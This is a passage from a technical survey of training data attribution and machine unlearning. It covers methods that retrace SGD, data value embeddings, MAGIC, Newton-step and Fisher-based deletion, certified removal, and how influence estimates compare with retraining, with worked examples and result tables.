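Storage is the larger burden. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) reports the storage needed for a small network whose weights take up 1.236 MB. With 50,000 MNIST digits in batches of 32, one epoch has 1,563 steps. Storing the weights at every step takes 38.64 GB for 20 epochs, or 1.932 GB for the last epoch alone. A model with a billion weights, at four bytes each, would need about 4 GB for every step. For SGD with momentum, Hara and colleagues point to a 2015 technique by Maclaurin and colleagues that avoids storing the weights.

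They also tested a version that needs less computation because it retraces only the last epoch. It estimates what would happen if training used an image for the first 19 epochs and skipped it in the twentieth.

### How far the error can grow

The recursion treats each batch's gradient as a straight line between the two runs, and the errors from doing so can build up. Hara and colleagues bound the total for non-convex losses. Suppose that no gradient is longer than $G$, no curvature exceeds $\Lambda$, the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the learning rate is $\gamma/\sqrt T$ throughout. Then

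$$\bigl\|(\theta'_T-\theta_T)-\hat d_T\bigr\|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma^2TG^2L}{\Lambda}\,e^{O(\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T)}.$$

The exponential in the error bound comes from the factor $I-\eta_tH_t$. Where the loss curves downwards, one step can enlarge an existing error by a factor of up to $1+\gamma\Lambda/\sqrt T$, so $T$ steps can multiply it by up to about $e^{\gamma\Lambda\sqrt T}$. If $\gamma\Lambda$ is 0.1, this worst-case factor is about 22,000 after 10,000 steps and nearly 500 million after 40,000. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper in 2019, noted that the bound becomes loose as training gets longer.

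For strongly convex losses the bound does not grow this way, but it is weak. It is always at least 1.4 times the largest difference that the same assumptions allow between the two runs, so an estimate of zero for every image would have a better guarantee.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, derived a bound for non-convex losses that does not depend on the number of steps, but under stronger assumptions. They assume that the learning rate falls fast enough that its sum over all steps is at most a fixed constant, however long the run is, which limits how far the two runs can drift apart. They also assume that the curvature shrinks as training proceeds.

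### Estimates against actual counterfactual runs

Since the bounds are so uninformative, the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. In the first, Hara and colleagues used datasets small enough that they could retrain without each example in turn. They drew 200 training and 200 validation examples from each of three sources: Adult, a table of personal attributes for predicting income; 20Newsgroups, limited to posts about IBM PC and Mac hardware; and MNIST, limited to the digits 1 and 7. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with two layers of eight units. They repeated the experiment 100 times with new samples.

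The true value for each example was the actual change in the weights multiplied by the validation gradient $u$. Two measures show how well the estimates match the true values. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. The Jaccard index uses the 20 examples with the most extreme true values, ten at each end, and the 20 selected using the estimates. It is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

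| Data | Model | Tau, retracing | Tau, influence formula | Jaccard, retracing | Jaccard, influence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20Newsgroups | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20Newsgroups | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
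| MNIST | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Retracing did better in every row, but the neural network results are modest. A tau of 0.45 means the estimate puts about 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. A Jaccard index of 0.25 means about 8 of the 20 most influential examples were on the estimated list.

The comparison also somewhat favours retracing, because the influence formula estimates how the minimum moves, while the true values here come from short training runs. Among the convex cases, the formula did worst on the logistic regression on MNIST, which was trained for only 200 steps. Hara and colleagues also found that small eigenvalues of the Hessian sometimes made the formula numerically unstable.

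For the neural networks, the Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added 1.0 to its diagonal, as Koh and Liang had suggested. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that this was fair, suspecting that Koh and Liang meant the constant to fix numerical problems, not to extend the formula to non-convex losses. The constant matters most in flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.01, for example, it reduces the estimated movement from 100 times the gradient to about the size of the gradient itself.

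### Cleaning MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the second experiment, Hara and colleagues used 50,000 training images from MNIST and 40,000 from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 more from each for validation. They did not corrupt any labels. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs, scored every training image by its influence on the validation loss, deleted the most harmful ones, trained again and measured the error on the test set. They repeated this with 30 random splits into training and validation data.

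They compared five other ways of choosing the images, including the influence formula, random choice, and two outlier detectors. One detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and flags images it reproduces badly. The other, an isolation forest, looked for images with unusual features in the trained network.

 The fifth alternative was the cheaper version of their own method, which retraces only the last epoch.

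Hara and colleagues plotted the test error after removing 1 to 10,000 images but gave no table of values. The MNIST plot covers errors from 0.7% to 1.1%, a range of 40 of the 10,000 test digits, and the CIFAR-10 plot covers errors from 15% to 19%. Both versions of the retracing method lowered the error significantly on both data sets when they removed between 10 and 100 images, and some of the gains remained significant up to 1,000. With 100 images removed, the error fell in 25 of the 30 MNIST runs and 26 of the 30 CIFAR-10 runs. The influence formula also lowered the error significantly, but by less. Random removal and the two outlier detectors did not lower it significantly.

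The autoencoder tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while retracing picked images with confusing shapes. Hara and colleagues argue that some of these should be deleted instead of relabelled, because even a person could not label them with confidence. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that nobody inspected the images before deletion, although an early version of the paper presented the method as a way to suggest images for users to check.

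As with the spam filter, this procedure includes retraining, so the gains are evidence only about the list of harmful images. The retraining in the main experiment was also partial, because the network trained on all the images for 19 epochs and skipped the harmful ones only in the last epoch. The data contained no planted errors, so there is no clean retraining to compare with and no way to calculate what share of the gap the procedure closed.

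The recursion could in principle be used to edit the weights. If it is run forwards with the pushes of the whole forget set added together, it needs only one vector and ends at an estimate of the total change in the weights. But each step would require a Hessian-vector product, which takes longer to compute than the gradient used in ordinary retraining, so the edit would save no time.

Suzuki and colleagues repeated the experiment storing only the final weights, which they used at every step when retracing the last epoch. This cut the storage on MNIST from 1.932 GB to 1.236 MB. Over ten random splits, accuracy improved about as much as it did with the stored steps. On MNIST it peaked after they removed 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set. Most of those images were probably labelled correctly. Because every Hessian is taken at the final weights, the calculation is close to an iterative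 solver for the influence formula that stops after one epoch. Much of the practical gain may therefore not depend on retracing the training steps exactly.

### Data value embedding

The backward walk must be repeated for each new validation set, because a new set changes $u$ and requires another pass through the stored steps. Wang and colleagues instead store vectors that can be reused for any validation loss. Each vector, called a data value embedding, is the $\hat d_T$ for an example's appearance at one particular step. Multiplying it by the gradient of a validation loss gives the example's influence on that loss.

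To compute the embeddings, they approximate each batch Hessian by the sum, over the batch, of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The embedding $e_z$ of an example used at step $s$ then depends only on gradients and on the embeddings of examples used later:

$$e_z=\eta_s\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)-\eta_s\sum_{t>s}\sum_{i\in B_t}\bigl(\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell_z(\theta_s)\bigr)\,e_i.$$

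The calculation starts at the last training step, where the sum is empty, and works backwards. An example loses influence when many similar examples follow it, so a wrong label seen early should affect the final model less than the same label seen late. The influence formula, however, gives both the same score.

Wang and colleagues compared the embeddings with actual retraining on MNIST, using a small network and removing one digit at a time from either the last epoch or all epochs. In both cases they report a high rank correlation with retraining for the embeddings and a very weak one for the influence formula. The test used plain SGD, but language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's step. For those models, the embeddings approximate Adam with SGD.

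They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. They compressed the gradients with random projections, and the embeddings took up 171 GB. Once training had finished, computing them was about 16 times as fast as the equivalent step in LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the influence formula. Because of the compression, the embeddings no longer have one entry per weight, so they can't be used directly as weight edits.

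In that run, the examples that most influenced the final model came at the very start of training and towards its end, with a long stretch of low influence in between. Retracing only the last part of such a run would miss the early examples. Diff-In, the method of Tan and colleagues, also adds up an example's influence over training.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is absent. A trained model's loss on a test example is a function of these weights, and its derivative with respect to $w_i$ measures the influence of example $i$. MAGIC computes that derivative exactly by differentiating backwards through the whole training run.

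For plain SGD, this is the same calculation as the backward walk of Hara and colleagues. MAGIC extends it to optimizers such as Adam by tracking the optimizer's internal state along with the weights. It saves a number of states that grows only with the logarithm of the run's length and recomputes the rest.

The other difference is that Ilyas and Engstrom adjust the training set-up to make training smooth. They point out that in many standard set-ups, a slight change in an example's weight can alter the derivative wildly, and then no method that adds up single-example scores can predict well. One simple way to make training smoother is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. The lack of smoothness may help explain the weak neural network results in the 200-example tests.

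To measure agreement with retraining, the researchers removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial weights and data order, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change, whereas the other methods' estimates were off by orders of magnitude and needed rescaling.

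The agreement weakened as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the derivative describes only small changes around the full training set. The effect of removing corrupted examples may be even harder to predict than that of removing a random subset of the same size, because errors that push the weights in the same direction add up, while the effects of random examples partly cancel.

Computing one derivative takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 network. Each test example requires a separate derivative. For cleaning a data set, however, one pass would score every training example, because the average loss on the validation set is a single number.

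Methods that also follow the course of training but need less computation do not share this accuracy. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with four billion weights on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that had taught each fact. TracIn and SOURCE, which approximates the updates along the training path, recovered less than 35% of them. A simple search for matching words did much better. The test measured retrieval, not how well the methods predict the result of retraining, and it did not include MAGIC.

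Ilyas and Engstrom name near-perfect unlearning as a possible use of their method, MAGIC. But MAGIC does not show how to edit the model's weights, because it differentiates one chosen number, such as a loss, and does not compute the change in each weight.

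## Erasing samples with a single weight update

A Newton step gives a change for every weight, so unlike MAGIC's scores, it can edit a model directly. The error it leaves matters most when a company has promised that a person's data are gone. Certified removal guarantees a limit on how well anyone who sees the edited model could tell it from a model trained without the deleted data. Guo and colleagues developed it for linear classifiers in 2020, and *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy et al., 2025) extended the analysis to models with about as many weights as training examples.

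### What one Newton step leaves behind

The Newton step uses a linear approximation of the gradient as a function of the weights. This approximation is exact for a squared loss, so one step gave the exact answer in the five-number example. For other losses, the gradient on the retained data is not exactly zero after the step.

Suppose a spam filter has one weight $\theta$ and gives every email containing a certain word the spam probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Ten training emails contain the word. Eight are labeled spam and two are not, and one of those two labels is wrong. Training sets the probability to 0.8, so $\theta\approx1.386$. Without the mislabeled email, eight of the remaining nine are labeled spam, so retraining would set the probability to 0.889 and $\theta$ to 2.079.

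The gradient of the deleted email is 0.8. Each email has a second derivative of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so the nine retained emails sum to 1.44. The Newton step is $0.8/1.44=0.556$ and takes $\theta$ to 1.942, about 80% of the way to the retrained weight. It changes the summed gradient on the nine emails from $-0.8$ to $-0.129$, whereas retraining would bring it to zero. A second step, with the gradient and Hessian recomputed at the new weight, takes $\theta$ to 2.073, which is 99% of the way, and leaves a gradient of $-0.006$.

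Anyone who has the retained data can compute this leftover and see that the filter did not come from training on those data alone.

### Hiding the leftover with noise

Guo and colleagues hide the leftover gradient by adding a random term $b^\top\theta$ to the loss before training. Training ends where the gradient on the data equals $-b$ instead of zero. After an edit, the gradient equals $-b$ plus the leftover. An observer who doesn't know $b$ can't separate the two, as long as the leftover is small compared with the usual size of $b$.

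Zou and colleagues add the noise to the edited weights instead. They require that, for any set of possible weights, the probability of landing in the set after editing and adding noise differs from the probability after retraining and adding noise by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, which is about 1.11 for $\epsilon=0.1$. Their noise $b$ has a density proportional to $e^{-C\|b\|}$, so moving its centre by a distance $r$ changes the density anywhere by a factor of at most $e^{Cr}$. If the edited weights lie within $r$ of the retrained ones, choosing $C=\epsilon/r$ therefore meets the requirement.

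The average length of this noise is $p/C$, or $pr/\epsilon$, where $p$ is the number of weights. With 1,000 weights and $\epsilon=1$, the noise is on average 1,000 times as long as the error it hides, so hiding even a small error can make predictions less accurate. Zou and colleagues proved that when the numbers of weights and examples grow in proportion, one Newton step is not enough to keep predictions accurate after the noise is added, even when deleting a single example. Two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions. Earlier proofs that one step is enough assumed far more examples than weights.

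Their analysis also covers forget sets that grow with the data, but only if they grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples the cube root is about 37, whereas a 10% error rate means 5,000 wrong labels. The condition describes what happens as the data set grows and is not a cut-off for any one data set, but the comparison suggests how far the proofs are from the usual repair problem.

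A repair also needs no added noise, because nobody has to hide that the data set once contained wrong labels. The noise would only lower accuracy. The second step still helps, because it reduces the error in the edit itself.

The reason to accept any error is that the edit is faster than retraining. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, timed a Hessian-based deletion, without certification noise, from a linear regression on California house prices. One deletion took 0.17 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for retraining. This comparison overstates the edit's speed advantage, because the retraining used 1,000 passes of gradient descent, and solving a regression with eight features directly takes a small fraction of a second.

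Saving computation on the Hessian can greatly reduce accuracy, even in a simple model. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites LCODEC, a method that updates only a subset of the weights. When LCODEC deleted 0.5% of the training data from a logistic regression on MNIST, accuracy fell by more than 10%.

### SSSE and the empirical Fisher matrix

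SSSE, short for Single-Step Sample Erasure, is the method that Peste and colleagues built to make the Newton step affordable for networks. It replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, which needs only one gradient per training example:

$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)^\top.$$

The edit is then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\frac{c}{n-k}\,\hat F^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

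where $S$ is the forget set, $k$ its size and $c$ a scale that the user has to tune.

The replacement is based on a property of models that output probabilities and train on the negative log of the probability given to the label. If the labels followed the model's probabilities, the average of these gradient products would equal the average Hessian. The filter for the ten emails meets this condition, because it gives spam a probability of 0.8 and eight of the ten emails are labeled spam. The second derivatives add up to $10\times0.16=1.6$, and the squared gradients also add up to $8\times0.04+2\times0.64=1.6$.

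When the condition fails, the empirical Fisher matrix and the Hessian can differ greatly. In the five-number example the gradients are 5, 4, 3, 2 and $-14$, so the empirical Fisher matrix is the average of their squares, 50, while the Hessian is 1. After 20 is deleted, SSSE with $c=1$ would change the fitted value by only $-0.07$. The correct change is $-3.5$, which SSSE gives with $c=50$.

If a model has one weight, a single scaling factor can exactly correct the mismatch between the empirical Fisher matrix and the Hessian, but with many weights the mismatch may differ between directions. In a two-class linear model, let $s$ be the probability the model gives to the opposite of an example's label. The example adds $s(1-s)\,xx^\top$ to the Hessian and $s^2\,xx^\top$ to the empirical Fisher matrix, so its Fisher term is $s/(1-s)$ times its Hessian term. Peste and colleagues show that the two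 matrices are proportional when $s$ is the same for every example.

Label noise tends to break that assumption. Suppose a model has fitted its clean examples to $s=0.001$ and its wrong labels only to $s=0.05$. The Fisher matrix then understates the curvature from clean examples by a factor of 999 and the curvature from wrong labels by a factor of 19, so no single value of $c$ corrects both. The five-number example has the same imbalance, since the bad value accounts for 196 of the sum of squared gradients, which is 250.

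SSSE also computes the matrix on all the training data, including the examples to delete. In a small two-class illustration, Peste and colleagues found that leaving them out brought the decision boundary noticeably closer to the retrained one. They kept the full-data version because they can then compute the inverse once and store it, so each deletion needs only the stored inverse and the samples to delete.

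### Building and storing the inverse

The matrix $\hat F$ is a sum of simple pieces, each made from one gradient, and this gives a way to build its inverse without inverting anything. The procedure starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, whose inverse is $I/\lambda$. It then adds the examples one at a time. Let $M_{i-1}$ be the inverse before example $i$ joins, $g_i$ the gradient of that example and $v_i=M_{i-1}g_i$. The new inverse is

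$$M_i=M_{i-1}-\frac{v_i\,v_i^\top}{n+g_i^\top v_i}.$$

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result for updating an inverse when a rank-one matrix is added to the original matrix. Each update takes one matrix-vector product and one outer product, so $n$ examples and $p$ weights require on the order of $np^2$ operations. The starting term $\lambda I$ remains in the matrix being inverted and guarantees that the inverse exists.

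Storage is the harder limit, because the inverse has $p^2$ entries. Peste and colleagues reduce this by dividing the weights into blocks of size $B$ and ignoring the entries that link different blocks. Memory then falls to the order of $pB$ and computation to the order of $npB$. Their face classifier has 40 separate outputs with 4,096 weights each. At four bytes per entry, a full inverse would take about 107 GB, while 40 blocks take 2.7 GB. The split loses no information because the outputs share no weights.

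For neural networks, splitting the matrix into blocks is an approximation, and it still takes a lot of storage. ResNet20, the network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, has about 270,000 weights, and blocks of 70,000 need up to about 76 GB. The same block size on a model with a billion weights would need 280 terabytes. Averaging gradients in groups of ten before adding them to the matrix cuts the number of matrix updates to a tenth without much harm to the results, but it doesn't reduce the storage.

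### Deleting faces, animals and photographs

Peste and colleagues deleted only correctly labelled data, as a company would after a privacy request. Retraining without good data usually lowers accuracy on similar data, so a successful edit in these tests does the same, whereas removing bad examples should improve the model.

The first test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "eyeglasses" or "wearing hat". A linear classifier took features from a network already trained on faces as input and averaged 89.5% test accuracy. The researchers then deleted some or all of the photographs showing one attribute, using only attributes present in at most 20% of the training photographs.

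They measured similarity on the deleted photographs. For each attribute they computed the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and added up the absolute differences between two models over all attributes. If $D$ is that total, their similarity ratio is

$$\gamma=\frac{D(\text{edited},\text{original})}{D(\text{edited},\text{original})+D(\text{edited},\text{retrained})}.$$

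The score is 0 if the edited model still behaves like the original and 1 if it behaves like the retrained one. With the best scale for the edit, the average score exceeded 0.8. The same edit with the true Hessian reached almost 0.9 without tuning the scale.

The table gives accuracy on the deleted photographs, averaged over all 40 attributes. The last column is the drop in accuracy caused by the edit divided by the drop caused by retraining.

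| Photographs deleted | Original model | After SSSE | Retrained | Share of the drop reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those with eyeglasses | 90.11% | 89.08% | 89.16% | 1.08 |
| All of those with eyeglasses | 90.05% | 87.94% | 87.20% | 0.74 |
| Half of those with hats | 91.31% | 90.48% | 90.24% | 0.78 |
| All of those with hats | 91.16% | 89.47% | 88.86% | 0.73 |

Accuracy on test photographs without the attribute stayed within 0.02 points of the retrained model's in all four cases. For both attributes, the edit reproduced less of the drop when the whole group was removed than when half of it was. The edit relies on a linear approximation that becomes less accurate as the forget set grows, which Peste and colleagues list as a weakness of the method.

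These figures are close to a best case, because the researchers chose the scale by comparing each edit with the retrained model it was meant to replace. For practical use, they propose retraining once after a trial deletion and reusing the scale found there. On CelebA, the best scale varied little between attributes and deletion rates, which supports that plan. However, when all the photographs with an attribute were deleted, the edited weights were about as far from the retrained weights as from the original ones, although the edited model's predictions were much closer to the retrained model's.

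Animals with Attributes 2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The researchers trained a linear classifier on network features, reaching 93.08% test accuracy, and deleted between 25% and 100% of the photographs of one animal at a time, for ten animals. They then compared confusion matrices, which show how often a model mistakes each class for each other class. A broken model can get the deleted photographs wrong, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a retrained one. For some range of scales, the edited model's mistakes were closer to the retrained model's than to the original's. But the best range for deleting a whole class differed from the best range for deleting part of one, and after partial deletions the edited model misclassified the deleted photographs more often than the retrained one did.

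The pattern was the same for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. For each of five classes, Peste and colleagues deleted either all or half of the images. With a well-chosen scale for the update, the edited network's accuracy was close to that of a network retrained from the same random starting point, and closer than after a single step of gradient ascent. Whole classes were easier to erase than half classes, perhaps because an edit can remove a class by changing mostly the last layer.

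Their explanation for the overshoot is that a random half of a class has nearly the same average gradient as the whole class. The edit uses only that gradient and a matrix computed on all the data, so it does not reflect how many images of the class remain. Using the gradient of the retained data instead helped slightly. At an exact minimum, the gradients of the removed and retained data would be equal and opposite, so the improvement suggests that the network had not reached one.

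Removing mislabelled images resembles deleting part of a class, since most images of every class stay in the training set. But the explanation applies less directly here, because a cat labelled "truck" has a very different gradient from a correctly labelled cat or truck. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Tan and colleagues later included SSSE in their tests on noisy labels.

### IAU and a single gradient step

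The IAU method of Liu and colleagues does without a Hessian. Its derivation starts from the influence formula, under which adding an example $z_+$ shifts the weights by $-\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla\ell_{z_+}$ and deleting $z_-$ shifts them by $\frac1nH^{-1}\nabla\ell_{z_-}$. The shifts are equal if the two gradients are opposite, so the inverse Hessian cancels from the comparison. Learning $z_+$ by one step of gradient descent is then the same as one step of gradient ascent on $z_-$. A second term descends on the retained data, which gives

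$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\eta\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)-\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)\Bigr),$$

where $R$ is the retain set and $\eta$ a learning rate.

Because of the cancellation, adding $z_+$ has the same effect as deleting $z_-$, but both effects still contain the inverse Hessian. Replacing the inverse Hessian with a learning rate brings back the problem of gradient ascent, which moves weights equally far in steep and flat directions. At an exact minimum, the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the second term only doubles the ascent step. The second term can help only to the extent that training stopped short of the minimum.

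IAU also changes the original training by adding a penalty on the length of each example's gradient. The penalty is meant to stop outliers with large gradients from dominating a later deletion, but it means the full method can't repair a model that was trained without it.

In the main tests, Liu and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the training data. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the edit took 19 seconds, compared with 424 for retraining, and the edited and retrained networks differed by 0.42 points in test accuracy. But the success rate of a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training data, differed by 20 points between the two networks on the deleted images. On CIFAR-100 with a 19-layer network, the accuracy gap was 2.88 points, the largest of the four methods compared. In a smaller network, the gaps in both accuracy and attack results grew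 as the deleted share rose from 1% to 10%.

The test of IAU that came closest to removing bad data used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. An isolation forest, the kind of outlier detector that did not help Hara and colleagues find harmful images, picked out 587 of 58,606 training images, and IAU deleted them. These outliers were only 1% of the data, but the accuracy gap was 1.41 points, compared with 0.09 for deleting a random 5% in the same kind of network. The attack results were closer to retraining for the outliers, with a gap of 0.58 points compared with 2.46 for the random images. Unusual photographs aren't necessarily mislabelled, and no test of IAU used wrong labels.

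### IMU and influence as a dose

*IMU* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) unlearns by gradient ascent and uses influence scores to weight each example. It computes the scores in the last layer only, where the loss is convex, with a Hessian taken over the forget set. Each score estimates how much the loss on the whole forget set would change if that example were absent. An example's weight is the square root of its score, divided by the sum of the square roots. The method runs for three epochs in the image experiments and doesn't need the retained data.

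The tests involved deleting a whole class of CIFAR-10, single subclasses of CIFAR-100 and one person from a set of pedestrian photographs. After the deletion of a CIFAR-10 class, a retrained network scored 94.41% on test images. IMU scored 91.67%, plain gradient ascent 72.43% and an earlier influence-based edit 79.33%, and all of them classified less than 1% of the deleted images correctly. On the CIFAR-100 subclasses, IMU was further behind retraining, with 63.75% against 74.05%.

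Another experiment restricted the ascent to the 5% of the forget set with the highest scores. Test accuracy was 93.78%, compared with 91.22% when the ascent used the whole forget set, and the network still misclassified every deleted image. This works when the forget set is a class because its images resemble one another, so forgetting a few carries over to the rest. Randomly mislabelled images have little in common, so ascent on 5% of them may not affect the other 95%. None of the experiments included corrupted labels, and Fan and colleagues warn that outliers and adversarial examples can distort the influence estimates the method depends on.

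### Reusing one Hessian step for similar examples

Thakur and colleagues keep the Hessian but try to use it only once. They delete a first example $z$ with an ordinary Hessian-based step, $\delta_z=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, where $H$ includes a small added multiple of the identity for stability. To delete a similar example $x$ afterwards, they move the weights again in the same direction, by

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{1-s_z}\,\delta_z.$$

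Here $\alpha$ is the Pearson correlation between the input features of $x$ and $z$, and $s_z=\nabla\ell_z^\top\delta_z$ is the self-influence of $z$. The second deletion needs only one multiplication and one addition per weight. On the house-price regression, it took 2.07 milliseconds instead of 169.54, making it 82 times as fast.

In a large data set with two identical examples, deleting the second should move the weights about as far as deleting the first. With $\alpha=1$ and a small $s_z$, the rule moves them about twice as far. The extra 1 comes from a step in the derivation that estimates how the gradient of $x$ changes after the first deletion. This step greatly overstates the change because it uses the Hessian of the whole training loss instead of the Hessian of $x$ alone. For the same reason, the rule moves the weights even when $\alpha=0$ and the two examples have nothing in common.

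Label errors would cause a second problem, because $\alpha$ depends only on the inputs. Two nearly identical emails, one wrongly labelled as spam and the other as not spam, have gradients that point in opposite directions. The rule would treat them alike and push the weights the wrong way for the second.

The errors grow quickly with the number of deletions. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the distance between the rule's weights and those from a full sequence of Hessian steps was 0.15 after 5 deletions, 1.24 after 20 and 3.85 after 50 (0.1% of the training set). Over the same range, a score comparing the edited model's accuracy with a retrained model's, where 1 is best, fell from 0.918 to 0.597. Thakur and colleagues motivate the method with corrupted sensors, compromised spam filters and poisoned training data, but their experiments delete ordinary examples from standard data sets.

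## Checking influence estimates against retraining in deep networks

A weight edit based on influence scores can only be as good as the scores. Hara and colleagues could test their scores by retraining without each example because their networks and data sets were small. With larger networks and data sets, cold-start retraining, which begins again from the original random weights, takes too long to repeat. Most tests therefore use warm-start retraining, which continues from the trained weights without the deleted example.

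### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with warm-start retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they measured the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of deleting influential training examples.

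In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, and the researchers had to add 0.001 to its diagonal to make it invertible. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Deeper networks also had lower correlations, and their loss surfaces were more sharply curved, so a linear estimate may fail sooner.

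They then tested standard image networks, using the 40 training images with the most influence on one test image. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
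| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST the estimates got worse as the networks got larger. On CIFAR-10 the estimates were better without weight decay for three of the five networks, so weight decay doesn't reliably improve them. For the small network, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the most influential training images with images of low influence. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) describes a similar comparison, repeated ten times, in which only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation.

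For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15. Retraining was part of the problem. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, account for randomness in training by predicting how deleting data changes the distribution of models that training can produce. In one small regression, deleting a certain example barely moved the average prediction but greatly widened the spread between runs.

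Random variation between training runs matters less when deleting thousands of mislabeled examples, because their combined effect can be much larger. However, the influence estimate then has to be accurate for a large change to the data.

### Deleting groups of examples

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the influence formula on groups of training examples in logistic regression. For each of five data sets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing many groups of similar examples, such as those that shared a feature value or affected the same test point. They then retrained without each group and compared the results with the formula's estimates.

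The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimated sizes were often far off. The formula usually got the direction right but underestimated the effect, except for groups whose removal lowers the test loss, which are the groups a repair needs to delete. One reason for this exception is that the loss flattens as it nears zero, so a straight-line estimate can overestimate the drop. This overestimate can hide a weight change that is too small, so an accurate loss estimate doesn't guarantee an accurate edit.

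The Newton step was much more accurate, which suggests that most of the error came from using curvature that still included the deleted examples. For $k$ identical examples, Koh and colleagues show that the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction is

$$\frac{1}{1-kh}$$

times the influence estimate, where $h$ is again each example's share of the curvature in its own direction. If 100 copies of a mislabelled email each supply 0.9% of it, the Newton change is ten times as large.

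Because this factor differs between groups, influence estimates can even rank the groups incorrectly. Koh and colleagues built artificial data where this happened, and other data where the influence and Newton estimates had opposite signs. They left open why the influence estimates worked so much better on real data.

They also examined groups that arise naturally. In a data set about chemicals and diseases, hand-written rules labelled the examples automatically. Ranking the rules by the estimated influence of their examples gave almost the same order as ranking them by the actual effect of removing those examples. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not, so a source's influence is a poor guide to its error rate.

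These results did not hold for deep networks. In preliminary tests, Basu and colleagues deleted groups of various sizes from a ResNet-18's training data. The correlations between influence estimates and retraining results ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

### Five parts of the gap

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that many of these mismatches arise because the influence formula accurately estimates a different quantity from the one retraining measures. To show this, they went from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing at a time and measuring how much the network's outputs changed.

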